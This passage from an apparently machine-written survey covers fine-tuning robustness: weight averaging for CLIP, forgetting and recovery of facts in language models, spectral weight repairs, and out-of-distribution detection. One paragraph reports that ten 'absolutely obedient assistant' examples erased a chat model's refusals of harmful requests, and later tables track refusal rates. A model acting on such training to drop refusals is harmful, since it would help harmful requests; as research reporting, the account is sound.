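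It is surprising that averaging the source and target models' weights works, because averaging can fail even when two networks compute the same function. Suppose a small network has two hidden units, one responding to $x_1$ and the other to $x_2$, and outputs the first minus the second. A second network has the same units in the opposite order, with output weights of −1 and 1, so it computes the same function. Averaging the two networks makes both output weights zero, so the result outputs zero for every input. Networks trained separately can differ in this way, but a target model starts from the source model's weights, so its units usually keep corresponding roles.

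Neyshabur and colleagues had found that fine-tuned copies of one source model lie in a shared low-loss basin. Wortsman and colleagues found a similar result between a source model and its fine-tuned copy. For every $\alpha$ and every collection, the averaged model's accuracy was at least the corresponding weighted mean of the two models' accuracies. On the sketches at $\alpha = 0.5$, the averaged model scored 53.9%, compared with a mean of about 47%.

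A low-loss path explains why the averaged network still works, but not why it beats both originals. The reason is clearer when fine-tuning changes only the head, because averaging the heads is then the same as averaging the two models' logits. If the source model gives a sketch logits of 5 for "beagle" and 2 for "collie", and the target model gives 2 and 3, the averages are 3.5 and 2.5. The answer is "beagle" because the source model's lead of 3 is larger than the target model's lead of 1. Wortsman and colleagues found that the source model's leads were typically larger on shifted pictures and the target model's on ImageNet, so each model tended to decide the answer where it was more accurate. When all the layers change, averaging the weights is not exactly the same as averaging the logits, and they describe the link between errors on familiar and shifted pictures as an open problem.

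Later work has used the same average outside image classification. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) reports that robots performed better in unfamiliar conditions, and *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the method to mathematical reasoning.

### What happens to the features

Accuracy on sketches could fall because the features have deteriorated or because the head no longer suits them. In *Feature Protection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested the features separately from the original head. They fine-tuned CLIP on the photographs in DomainNet and saved copies along the way. For each copy, they froze the features and trained a new head on sketches. Heads trained on later copies were less accurate, so the features themselves had lost information about sketches.

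Tan and colleagues conclude that the network lost general features and gained ones specific to the fine-tuning pictures. They measured the loss of general features directly, using new heads, but their evidence for the gain is mainly the higher accuracy on the fine-tuning style. Mai and colleagues found that features improved for classes absent from fine-tuning. The two findings are compatible if fine-tuning improves features for the style it includes and damages them for styles it leaves out.

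Tan and colleagues also compared methods for limiting the damage when fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet. Three of the methods add a penalty to the training loss for moving either the weights or the outputs (distillation) away from the source model's. For each method with an adjustable setting, the table shows results for the setting that did best on the shifted collections.

| Method | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted collections |
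|---|---|---|
| Source model | 68.3 | 58.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.5 | 53.8 |
| Penalty on the size of weight changes (L1) | 79.9 | 61.6 |
| Penalty on squared weight changes (L2) | 76.9 | 61.4 |
| Distillation | 82.5 | 62.2 |
| Low-rank updates, rank 2 | 75.8 | 59.0 |
| Weight averaging, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 80.5 | 63.5 |

Weight averaging had the best shifted accuracy, but distillation was more accurate on ImageNet. With $\alpha = 0.6$, averaging scored 82.4% on ImageNet and 61.9% on the shifted tests, almost the same as distillation. Low-rank updates did worst of the five methods. Raising the rank from 2 to 32 increased ImageNet accuracy to 79.6% but lowered shifted accuracy to 56.9%. These results may understate what low-rank updates can do, because Tan and colleagues list only one learning rate, and Shuttleworth and colleagues had found that forgetting under low-rank updates depends on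 the learning rate.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the source model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's features as a short list of active concepts, such as "ladder" or "red paint". They used it to measure how many of the source model's concepts remained active after fine-tuning. Their method, SAE-FT, lets fine-tuning strengthen or weaken concepts already active in a picture but penalises changes that activate new ones.

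The shifted accuracy below is the mean over the five collections without ObjectNet.

| Method | ImageNet | Mean of four shifted collections | Source concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 68.3 | 59.5 | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 19% |
| Weight averaging, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 81.7 | 64.4 | 43% |
| Penalty on any change in features | 82.8 | 64.5 | 67% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 78% |

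Five years after Wortsman and colleagues' paper, the best method in this comparison improves on their weight averaging by 0.2 points on shifted pictures and 1.2 points on ImageNet. Three methods that also train CLIP's text encoder scored between 60.6% and 64.4% on the shifted pictures. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports a similar ranking on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, with weight averaging at 66.6%, three other methods at 64.7% to 65.5%, and full fine-tuning at 60.4%.

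Keeping more of the source model's concepts made little difference to shifted accuracy beyond a certain point. Weight averaging kept 43% of them and SAE-FT kept 78%, with almost the same shifted accuracy. The 19% for full fine-tuning is hard to interpret because the autoencoder's reconstruction error on that model was 128% of the variance in the features, too high for it to describe them usefully. Some concepts may have survived in a form that the autoencoder could not detect.

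The amount of accuracy lost on shifted pictures after full fine-tuning varies between experiments. In the table the loss is only 0.4 points, but Wortsman and colleagues' fine-tuned model averages 54.9% on the same four collections, a loss of more than four points. (Morelli and colleagues took their 59.1% from another paper.) Training details can produce a gap this large. When Wortsman and colleagues changed the learning rate tenfold, accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 on shifted pictures. Training time also matters. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes CLIP gradually losing accuracy on shifted pictures during extended fine-tuning.

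Weight averaging works less reliably when the source model is poor at the task. On wildlife pictures from new camera locations, Morelli and colleagues scored models by macro F1, which gives every species equal weight and counts both missed and false identifications. The source model scored 11.0, full fine-tuning 35.6 and the equal average 30.8. Averaging with the best value of $\alpha$ scored 33.1, while SAE-FT scored 38.1. However, Wortsman and colleagues found that equal averaging raised the score of a larger CLIP model from 39.9 to 46.1, although its source model scored only 15.5.

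These 2026 comparisons mostly use a CLIP model from 2021. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) have since extended the tests in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* to SigLIP 2, a 2025 model that also learns from images and text. They fine-tuned each model separately on each of eight ImageNet variants, testing it each time on the other seven. The variants are much smaller than ImageNet, so this is a harsher test than fine-tuning on the full collection.

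SigLIP 2 started with an average accuracy of 59.3% and lost 25.7 points after full fine-tuning. Averaging its weights with the source model's reduced the loss to 7.3 points, and penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most to the source model reduced it to 3.1 points. A CLIP model pre-trained on two billion captioned images fell from 53.5% to 16.1%.

Much of this collapse depended on how Hwang and colleagues trained the models. A version of the same CLIP model that had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet lost 38.1 points when trained with stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, but only 4.8 points with the AdamW optimizer at 0.00001. Newer and larger source models can therefore still lose a great deal in fine-tuning, but the size of the loss also depends on the training settings.

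### Average accuracy and single pictures

All of these results are averages over a test set, so they don't show which pictures a model gets wrong. On ImageNet-R, Wortsman and colleagues' source model was right on 77.6% of the pictures and their target model on 65.6%. The 12-point difference is the share of answers that fine-tuning changed from right to wrong, minus the share it changed from wrong to right. Fine-tuning could have produced these same two accuracies by changing 12% of the answers from right to wrong and correcting none, or by changing 34.4% from right to wrong and correcting 22.4%.

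Comparing the models picture by picture would show which case is true, but it might not help with new pictures. Andreassen and colleagues collected the ImageNet pictures that every ordinary network in their comparison had misclassified. A model with high effective robustness got 237 of them right. These 237 came from 198 classes, and the researchers inspected them all without finding a pattern.

A developer who knows only that the target model scores 65.6% on renditions can't tell which ones it is likely to get wrong. For that, the developer needs a score that varies from picture to picture, such as a model's confidence.

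### Whether the style is really new

Sketches are unlike the photographs in ImageNet, but CLIP learned from pictures from across the web, which include many sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters. They labelled thousands of pictures by hand as natural images or renditions and trained classifiers to sort the rest. In a public web collection of about 200 million captioned pictures, at least 7.9%, or about 16 million, were renditions.

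They then trained one CLIP model from scratch on 57 million natural images and another on an equally large random sample of the full collection. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy on standard test sets.

| Training pictures | Tests with natural images | Tests with renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9 | 22.0 |
| Random sample | 37.6 | 40.7 |

The two models did about equally well on natural images, so the gap on renditions comes from the style of the training pictures rather than a general difference in quality. Removing only the training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures is not enough to reveal this gap. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) found that CLIP stayed robust after such filtering, but sketches of other animals and objects remained in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues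 later counted about 11 million renditions in one of the filtered training sets.

A CLIP model might still have to combine what it learned from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats to recognize a sketch of a dog. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds that CLIP can do this only weakly and that its success depends on which classes appear in the test style during training.

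Sketches are outside the fine-tuning distribution but well represented in CLIP's pre-training data, so a drop in accuracy on sketches after fine-tuning is largely a loss of something CLIP had learned from examples. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the source model's weights can restore it because the source model still has it. If a style is new to both models, as an unusual kind of medical scan might be, there may be much less to restore. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' model trained only on natural images would be a good starting point for testing this, but they did not fine-tune it.

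## Forgetting and recovery experiments in language models

When averaging with the source model restores an ability, the ability may come entirely from the source model's weights, so the recovery doesn't show whether the target model still has it. Researchers have studied this question most closely in language models, using facts that the source model gets right and the target model gets wrong. Like the truck photograph, these facts lie outside the fine-tuning distribution but appeared in the pre-training data. The target model keeps its output vocabulary, so a missing output cannot explain its wrong answers.

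A model can retain a fact in its weights without using it to answer a plain question. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call a drop in performance "spurious forgetting" when the underlying knowledge remains intact. They began with Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 chatbot that refused every harmful request in their test. After they trained it for ten passes on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant, it refused none. Training it for ten passes on ten examples of refusals then raised its refusal rate to about 99%.

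This recovery is weak evidence that the original safety training had survived, because refusing is a general behavior that ten examples might be enough to teach again. The same objection applies whenever retraining could supply the knowledge it is supposed to uncover. Researchers can control for this by testing the model on facts that the retraining left out and that nobody could infer from the facts it included.

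### Facts left out of the retraining

Zheng and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on 100,000 short biographies of invented people, fine-tuned it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new invented people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%, and later rose to only about 20%.

At each stage, they also retrained a copy of the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The copy scored nearly 100% during the first 150 steps and still scored 96% at the end. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero.

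The weights therefore still held almost all the facts, but anyone questioning the model without retraining it would have got at most one right answer in five. (The 20% counts only the first word piece of each answer, while the 96% requires the whole answer, so the true gap is probably larger.)

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied the same control to methods meant to delete knowledge. After unlearning, training a model on some of the targeted facts restored 88% of its original accuracy on other targeted facts that could not be guessed from the first set.

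### Old facts that return without retraining

In a more recent experiment, a model recovered old facts without being trained on them again. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, pre-trained a small Transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each attribute, such as birthplace or employer, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves, one for group A and the other for group B.

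Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly, to 94% after 1,000 steps. When the answers came only from group B's half, recall of group A fell to 53% within 30 steps, climbed back to 93% and then declined to 75%. They call these phases collapse, recovery and erosion.

The new data contained nothing about group A, so the model could not have relearned those facts from it. Even when performance was lowest, the model ranked the correct answer first among the answers in group A's half for 97% of the facts. It was choosing answers from the wrong half, much as the image classifiers chose fine-tuned classes over classes absent from fine-tuning.

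### How a shared shift hides the facts

To explain the three phases, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler network that stores facts as key-value pairs. The key stands for the question ("Where was this person born?") and the value for the answer. The network computes a hidden state $h_i = W_1k_i$ from the key $k_i$, rescales it to a fixed length, and applies a second matrix to get the logits. It needs three ingredients to reproduce the collapse, recovery and erosion.

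**Keys with a shared part.** Each key combines a direction $\mu$ common to all facts with a random direction $e_i$ of its own:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Questions about birthplaces, for example, resemble each other whoever they concern. In a space with many dimensions, the random parts are almost perpendicular, so any two keys have an inner product of about $\alpha$. Training on a new fact therefore moves the hidden state of every old fact too. If $\bar\delta$ is the average error gradient over the new facts, each old hidden state moves at a rate of approximately

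$$\dot h_{\text{old}} \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so their hidden states shift together and keep their positions relative to one another.

If all the new answers are in group B's half, the errors all push probability toward that half. The resulting shared shift raises that half's logits for every question. The logits within group A's half keep their order, as they did for trucks and buses in the image classifier, so subtracting the shift restores the right answer.

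**Normalization.** The rescaling step makes the collapse reversible. Suppose a hidden state has an individual part of length 3, which identifies the fact. If the network rescales every state to length 1, this part has length 1 when there is no shift. A perpendicular shift of length 4 makes the whole state 5 long, so rescaling leaves the individual part with a length of only 0.6. If $s$ is the length of the shift, $\sigma$ that of the individual part and $d$ the number of hidden dimensions, the shift changes at the rate

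$$\dot s = \alpha\sqrt d\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\gamma_{\text{shared}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{own}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

Here $\gamma_{\text{shared}}$ measures how strongly the shared direction favours the new facts' correct answers over the model's current predictions, and $\gamma_{\text{own}}$ measures the same for their individual parts. Early in fine-tuning, the individual parts point to wrong answers, so $\gamma_{\text{own}}$ is negative and the shift grows. Once the model has learned the new facts, $\gamma_{\text{own}}$ is positive and $\gamma_{\text{shared}}$ is close to zero, because the shared direction can select the correct half but not the correct answer within it. The shift now masks the information the model needs for the new facts, so training removes the shift and the model recovers the old facts.

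Removing any one condition changed the outcome. When the keys had little shared structure, or the new answers were spread over both halves, only gradual forgetting occurred. Without normalization, recall of the old facts collapsed and never recovered.

Erosion instead occurs because each old key also overlaps slightly with particular new keys. The resulting changes differ from fact to fact, and nothing in the equations reverses them. When the simple network got an old fact wrong, it output the answer for the most similar new fact twice as often as the answer for a random new fact.

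Results from the simple network also suggest why retraining on half of the old questions can restore the other half. When Palit and colleagues included 16 of its 128 old facts in fine-tuning, recall of the other 112 fell only to 50% at its lowest, instead of 17%, because the included facts counteracted the shift that all the old facts shared. Final recall improved less, to 62% instead of 54%, because including some facts does little to prevent the erosion of others.

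In the Transformer, they tested the explanation by subtracting the average change in logits over all the old facts about an attribute. At the lowest point of the collapse, this raised recall of group A from 53% to 99%. The correction is the same for everyone in the group, so the information about who was born where had to come from the fine-tuned network.

### Removing one direction from each weight update

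Palit and colleagues designed these data to meet the conditions of their model. They then used OLMo 2 1B, a language model pre-trained on real text, which answered correctly on 87% of 422 test facts. They fine-tuned it either on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, citizenships and languages, or on real products and their manufacturers. None of the new answers began with the same word piece as an answer to a test fact.

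After fine-tuning, the team subtracted the source weights from the target weights to get the update to each matrix. Singular value decomposition writes such an update as a sum of simple matrices, ordered by strength, each of which turns one input direction into one output direction:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1u_1v_1^\top + \sigma_2u_2v_2^\top + \dots$$

If all the new facts push the old ones in the same direction, the first term of the update should contain much of that push. The team removed this term from each of 112 matrices and left everything else as trained. It typically made up about 15% of the update's squared size. The table gives the percentage of facts recalled.

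| New facts | Steps | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, after removal | New facts, as trained | New facts, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Subtracting a random matrix of the same size and form did not change recall of the old facts. The real edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but it seems to have done more than undo some of the training. At 66% recall of the new facts, the edited model recalled 79% of the old ones, while the model had recalled 72% when ordinary training on the products reached the same level.

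Without the edit, old facts partly returned during training on invented people but kept declining during training on real products. Palit and colleagues attribute this difference to the clues a product gives about its maker, as when a car model suggests a carmaker. In their account, the shared direction keeps helping with the new facts, so training does not remove it. However, the two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and the result comes from a single model with one billion parameters.

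When a repair uses the source weights, those weights may have supplied the missing knowledge. Undoing the whole update, for example, would restore every old fact whether or not the target model had kept any of them. But this edit left most of the update in place, and a single direction per matrix is unlikely to contain separate answers to hundreds of questions. The edit is therefore good evidence that the target model had kept many of the facts it no longer produced.

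### Fast suppression and slow drift

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how long hidden knowledge lasts if fine-tuning continues. They used an artificial grammar whose rules they knew completely. Each sequence starts as one symbol and grows to 16 over four rounds. In each round, the grammar replaces every symbol with one of six pairs of symbols that can stand for it. The team trained a Transformer to predict these sequences, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol. The fine-tuning data therefore lacked half of the original rules and contained no new ones.

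Before fine-tuning, about half of the rules used in the sequences the model generated were ones the team later deleted. Fine-tuning quickly cut this share to nearly zero, starting with the rules of the last round, which produce the visible symbols, and ending with those of the first.

Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's frozen features to test whether it still represented the deleted rules. Suppose the symbol P can become "ab" or "cd", and fine-tuning deletes the "cd" rule. They would train the probe to recognise P in sequences containing "ab", then test it on sequences containing "cd".

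This design addresses the objection that a probe may learn the task by itself. A probe trained on "cd" could learn to link it to P from its own training data, but one that has never seen "cd" can succeed only if the network still gives "cd" and "ab" similar features. This second probe was still almost perfectly accurate long after the model had stopped writing "cd", and its accuracy fell only after the model had received orders of magnitude more training.

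A successful probe shows that information is present in the features but not that the network uses it. Luo and colleagues therefore also measured how well the model predicted a permitted continuation after a context full of deleted rules. Its predictions stayed close to the best possible for about as long as the features survived. The model still used the deleted rules to interpret the context, but when it continued a sequence whose first half contained them, it wrote the second half almost entirely with permitted rules.

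At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression took about ten times as long, but the other kind of forgetting, the loss of features, took about a hundred times as long. This would be expected if a steady push causes suppression and random fluctuations cause the loss of features. With a steady push, a weight takes 100 steps to move a distance of 100 step lengths. If each step goes randomly forwards or backwards, it typically takes about 10,000. When the steps are ten times smaller, the same distance is 1,000 step lengths, which takes 1,000 steps with a steady push and about a million with random steps.

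Luo and colleagues confirmed that the continuing suppression did not cause the damage to the features. When they changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down answers that were already very unlikely, the features still deteriorated on the same schedule. Pulling the weights strongly enough towards the source weights preserved the features without preventing the suppression.

### Relearning compared with learning from scratch

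Researchers often take fast relearning as a sign that knowledge survived. Judging whether relearning is fast requires a baseline. Luo and colleagues retrained their fine-tuned models on the full grammar and counted the steps until the deleted rules made up 45% of the rules in generated sequences, close to the original half. Their baseline was the same network trained from random weights.

| Rules | Retraining begins after suppression but before the features drift | Retraining begins after the features are lost |
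|---|---|---|
| First round (highest level) | Faster than from scratch, by the largest factor | Faster than from scratch |
| Second and third rounds | Faster than from scratch | Slower than from scratch |
| Last round (lowest level) | Slower than from scratch | Slower than from scratch |

The lowest-level rules took longer to relearn than to learn the first time, even while the probe could still decode them almost perfectly. A new network learns these rules in very few steps, but a fine-tuned one must first undo their suppression, so slow relearning does not prove that the rules were erased. At every level, relearning time began to rise while the probe's accuracy was still close to 100%. These times come from a single training run.

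Luo and colleagues took a 34-million-parameter model pre-trained on passages that mixed English and French sentences, and fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped producing French well before 100 steps. When they retrained it on mixed text after 100 steps of English fine-tuning, its French recovered almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, recovery took nearly as long as teaching French to a model that had only seen English.

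The English-only model is the important control. It learned French faster than a network with random weights did, because some of what it had learned from English carried over. If the only comparison had been with random weights, this help from English would have looked like retained knowledge of French.

The loss of French seems to conflict with the result of Zheng and colleagues, who recovered 96% of facts after 62,500 steps on new people. The learning rate, which was 0.000005 in the biography experiment and 0.00006 in the bilingual one, may explain part of the difference. If the time to erosion grows with the inverse square of the learning rate, as in the grammar, erosion would take 144 times as long at a rate twelve times lower. But the models and tasks also differed, and nobody has measured this scaling across both. In larger models that write code, Luo and colleagues saw the separation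 between suppression and drift only in some cases.

### Repairing the weights without retraining

Developers have a more practical reason to care about recovery, since they want to restore lost abilities without giving up what fine-tuning added. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, separately on seven tasks and tested the 14 fine-tuned models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three percentage points, 55 rose by at least three, and 41 changed by less than that.

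Abro and Tahir's repair needs the source and target weights but no data. It decomposes each weight update as Palit and colleagues did, keeps only the terms whose strength exceeds a threshold, and adds them to the source weights. For a square matrix, the threshold is about 2.86 times the median strength. In one Llama matrix, only 30 of 3,072 terms exceeded it. Abro and Tahir reason that the strong terms contain what the task required, while the many weak ones look like noise left over from thousands of small training steps.

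The repair recovered an average of 80.9% of the loss on the 30 damaged scores. It kept 73.1% of the gains on the 55 improved scores and 97.3% of the accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks. An equal average of the source and target weights recovered 76.3% of the loss but kept only 55.8% of the gains.

The averages hide large differences, as these percentage scores for Qwen show.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Source | Target | Repaired |
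|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | School mathematics | 93.0 | 1.1 | 81.6 |
| Medical questions | General knowledge | 47.7 | 36.7 | 50.3 |
| Pronoun puzzles | School mathematics | 93.0 | 57.1 | 88.0 |
| Pronoun puzzles | Science questions | 86.4 | 63.1 | 74.2 |
| Sentence inference | Science questions | 86.4 | 77.1 | 75.2 |
| Logic questions | School mathematics | 93.0 | 85.3 | 82.5 |

The repair restored most of the mathematics accuracy lost in medical fine-tuning, although equal averaging did slightly better, at 85.9%. It recovered only about half of the accuracy on science questions lost in training on pronoun puzzles, and in the last two rows it made things worse. The repair also damaged an ability that fine-tuning had barely affected. After training on logic questions, Qwen's general knowledge score was still within three points of the source model's 47.7%, but the repair cut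 it to 28.9%.

The repair also usually moved safety behaviour back towards the source model's. Fine-tuning on pronoun puzzles lowered Llama's refusal of harmful requests from 88% to 75.5%, and the repair raised it to 84%. But after Qwen's medical fine-tuning, the repair lowered its refusal rate from 99.5% to 91.5%, below the source model's 95%. Abro and Tahir trained each model only once, so some smaller differences may be specific to that run.

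These results are weaker evidence about what the target model had retained than the removal of a single direction. In Qwen fine-tuned on pronoun puzzles, the repaired update was only 31% as large as the original, so the repair moved the weights most of the way back to the source model. Much of the recovered mathematical ability may come from those source weights. But shrinking the update does not explain the whole effect. When Abro and Tahir adjusted the threshold to keep half the update's size, the repair still balanced recovery and retained gains better than equal averaging did on both models they compared.

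Palit and colleagues' repair removes the strongest term of each update, while Abro and Tahir's keeps the strongest terms and removes the weak ones. Both repairs could be right if the main source of damage changes during training. In Palit and colleagues' Transformer, the effect of removing the strongest term had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the shared shift at the bottom of the collapse, but this had fallen to 0.49 after 1,200 steps. Abro and Tahir repaired models after three full passes through the training data, when the kind of accumulated noise Luo and colleagues describe may matter more. Applying both repairs to the same model throughout fine-tuning would test this explanation.

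## Detection tests: which model recognises an unfamiliar input

A system can detect unfamiliar inputs and abstain on them, as an alternative to repairing the weights. A detector computes a score for each input and rejects the input if its score is on the wrong side of a threshold. The score can come from the source model, the target model or both.

The simplest score is the target model's confidence, but softmax can assign a breed label to a truck with high confidence. Distance-based scores instead compare an input's features with those of the fine-tuning examples, so even the source model can serve as a detector. Although it wasn't trained on the new task, a developer can run the fine-tuning examples through it, store their features, and measure how far a new input's features lie from them.

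### Distances and false positives

The nearest-neighbour score rescales every list of features to length 1 and takes the distance from the input to its $k$-th nearest fine-tuning example. The Mahalanobis distance uses the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary in each direction:

$$D(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

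Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to a deviation in a direction where familiar inputs vary a lot. Suppose one class has its average at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 10 along the first feature and 1 along the second. An input at (10, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1, and an input at (0, 5) has a squared distance of 25, although the second is closer to the average in Euclidean distance.

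Besides AUROC, researchers report the false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95). They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. If a threshold that accepts 95 of 100 dog photographs also accepts 10 of 50 truck photographs, the FPR95 is 20%. A lower FPR95 is better, and an uninformative score gives 95%.

### Source features without fine-tuning

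Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, compared RoBERTa's features before and after fine-tuning. In most tests, the familiar texts were newsgroup posts on 20 topics and the unfamiliar texts came from other collections. In one other test, both came from a single news collection but covered different topics. The table gives the FPR95, in per cent, for detection by Mahalanobis distance.

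| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Source model | After ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | RTE sentence pairs | 0 | 28.5 |
| Newsgroup posts | SST-2 film reviews | 0 | 8.7 |
| Newsgroup posts | IMDB film reviews | 1.2 | 20.6 |
| IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | 0.4 | 61.8 |
| News on some topics | News on other topics | 93.9 | 46.7 |

On RTE, the best fine-tuned model still accepted 24.8% of the unfamiliar texts, although its AUROC was 0.952. On SST-2, a model fine-tuned with a method designed for detection accepted only 1.5%.

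The result reverses in the last row, where the unfamiliar texts came from the same collection. There the source model did hardly better than guessing, and fine-tuning halved the error. Uppaal and colleagues explain both results by how the features cluster. In the source model, newsgroup posts form one tight cluster, with an average angle of only 1.5 degrees between the centres of different topics. A single pass of fine-tuning widened that angle to 91 degrees. The source model therefore separates newsgroup posts from film reviews easily but barely separates one topic from another. Fine-tuning pulls the topics apart, which helps with new topics but leaves space between them where other kinds of text can fall.

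Longer fine-tuning made the model worse at detecting other kinds of text. In one set-up, AUROC on RTE fell from 95.5% after one pass through the data to 91.9% after ten. Linear probing keeps the source features, but it classified only 61% of newsgroup posts correctly, against 86% for full fine-tuning. A developer could avoid the trade-off by keeping both models, one to classify inputs and one to detect unfamiliar ones, but would have to run each input through both.

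The near-perfect scores may be partly due to easy tests. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, point out that newsgroup posts are much longer than the texts in SST-2 and RTE. If the features reflect length, a detector could separate these collections without recognising anything about their content.

### Inputs familiar only from pre-training

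The source model already has detailed features for trucks, which can make trucks harder to detect as unfamiliar. Miyai and colleagues tested such inputs with networks pre-trained on ImageNet. They froze the features, trained a new head on a smaller collection such as CIFAR-100, and showed the network ImageNet pictures of classes that the new task lacked. Some source networks had learned from labelled pictures and others without labels, for example by matching altered versions of the same picture.

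The table gives results for ResNet-50 with a CIFAR-100 head. The last three columns show AUROC, in per cent, for separating CIFAR-100 images from unfamiliar ones. LSUN is a collection of low-resolution scenes, used as inputs unlike the pre-training data.

| Source training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | LSUN, by confidence | ImageNet, by confidence | ImageNet, by nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
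| With labels | 73.8 | 74.1 | 80.0 | 100 |
| Without labels (BYOL) | 76.5 | 75.1 | 72.5 | 100 |
| Without labels (SwAV) | 76.3 | 74.5 | 71.7 | 100 |
| Without labels (MoCo v2) | 71.9 | 68.9 | 49.2 | 100 |

The network built from MoCo v2 was nearly as accurate as the one trained with labels, but its confidence was no better than guessing at detecting ImageNet pictures. BYOL and SwAV gave more accurate classifiers than training with labels did, but worse detectors of ImageNet pictures. CLIP also detected them poorly, with an AUROC of 61.1% when given a CIFAR-10 head, against 95.8% for a network trained with labels.

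Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how training arranges the classes. Training with labels gathers all trucks in one place, while training without labels tends to scatter them. Suppose a head for two breeds uses two features as its logits. If every truck lies near (1, 1), the breeds nearly tie and the confidence is about 0.5. If the trucks are spread between (3, 0) and (0, 3), those at either end get a breed label with confidence 0.95. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a tight cluster of trucks could lie deep inside one breed's region. The paper illustrates the arrangement with a drawing, not a map of the actual boundaries.

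Familiarity to the source model can therefore be misleading. It doesn't show that an input belongs to the fine-tuning distribution, since the source model can recognise both beagles and trucks. The source model's detailed features for a truck can also lead the fine-tuned head to give a confident answer, even though the head was never trained on trucks.

The nearest-neighbour column uses the same frozen features as the head, so those features contained the information needed to reject the pictures, but the head's confidence did not reflect it. The scores of 100% probably overstate how well the nearest-neighbour method works. CIFAR pictures are 32 pixels wide and look blurred when enlarged, while ImageNet pictures are sharp, so blur alone might separate them. On Caltech-101, a collection of ordinary photographs, nearest neighbours raised the MoCo v2 network's AUROC from 85.4% to 96.4%. For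 a Vision Transformer trained with labels, they made almost no difference (98.6% either way).

### Full and light fine-tuning with few examples

How much worse the target model gets at detecting unfamiliar inputs also depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. In *Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Vision Transformer on between two and 16 pictures per class, and on all the data. They compared full fine-tuning and linear probing with adapters and prompts, two lightweight methods that freeze the original weights. Adapters are small trainable modules inserted into each layer, and prompts are trainable vectors added to each layer's input.

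One of their scores was the energy score, which comes from the logits:

$$E(x) = \log\sum_k \exp(o_k)$$

Unlike confidence, the energy score depends on the overall level of the logits. Logits of 2 and 1 give the same confidence as −6 and −7, but their energy scores are 2.3 and −5.7. Some papers define the score with the opposite sign. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for models fine-tuned on ImageNet, using this score and averaging over four unfamiliar collections.

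| Pictures per class | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Adapters | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.1 | 87.6 | 85.4 | 87.1 |
| 4 | 78.9 | 89.9 | 89.5 | 87.4 |
| 16 | 86.8 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 89.9 |
| All | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.0 | 90.2 |

With two pictures per class, full fine-tuning was much worse at detection, but with all the data the methods were nearly equal. Dong and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning discards general knowledge that helps with detection. Overfitting also contributed, since with two pictures per class the fully fine-tuned model was a worse classifier, at 54.9% accuracy against 64.0% for linear probing.

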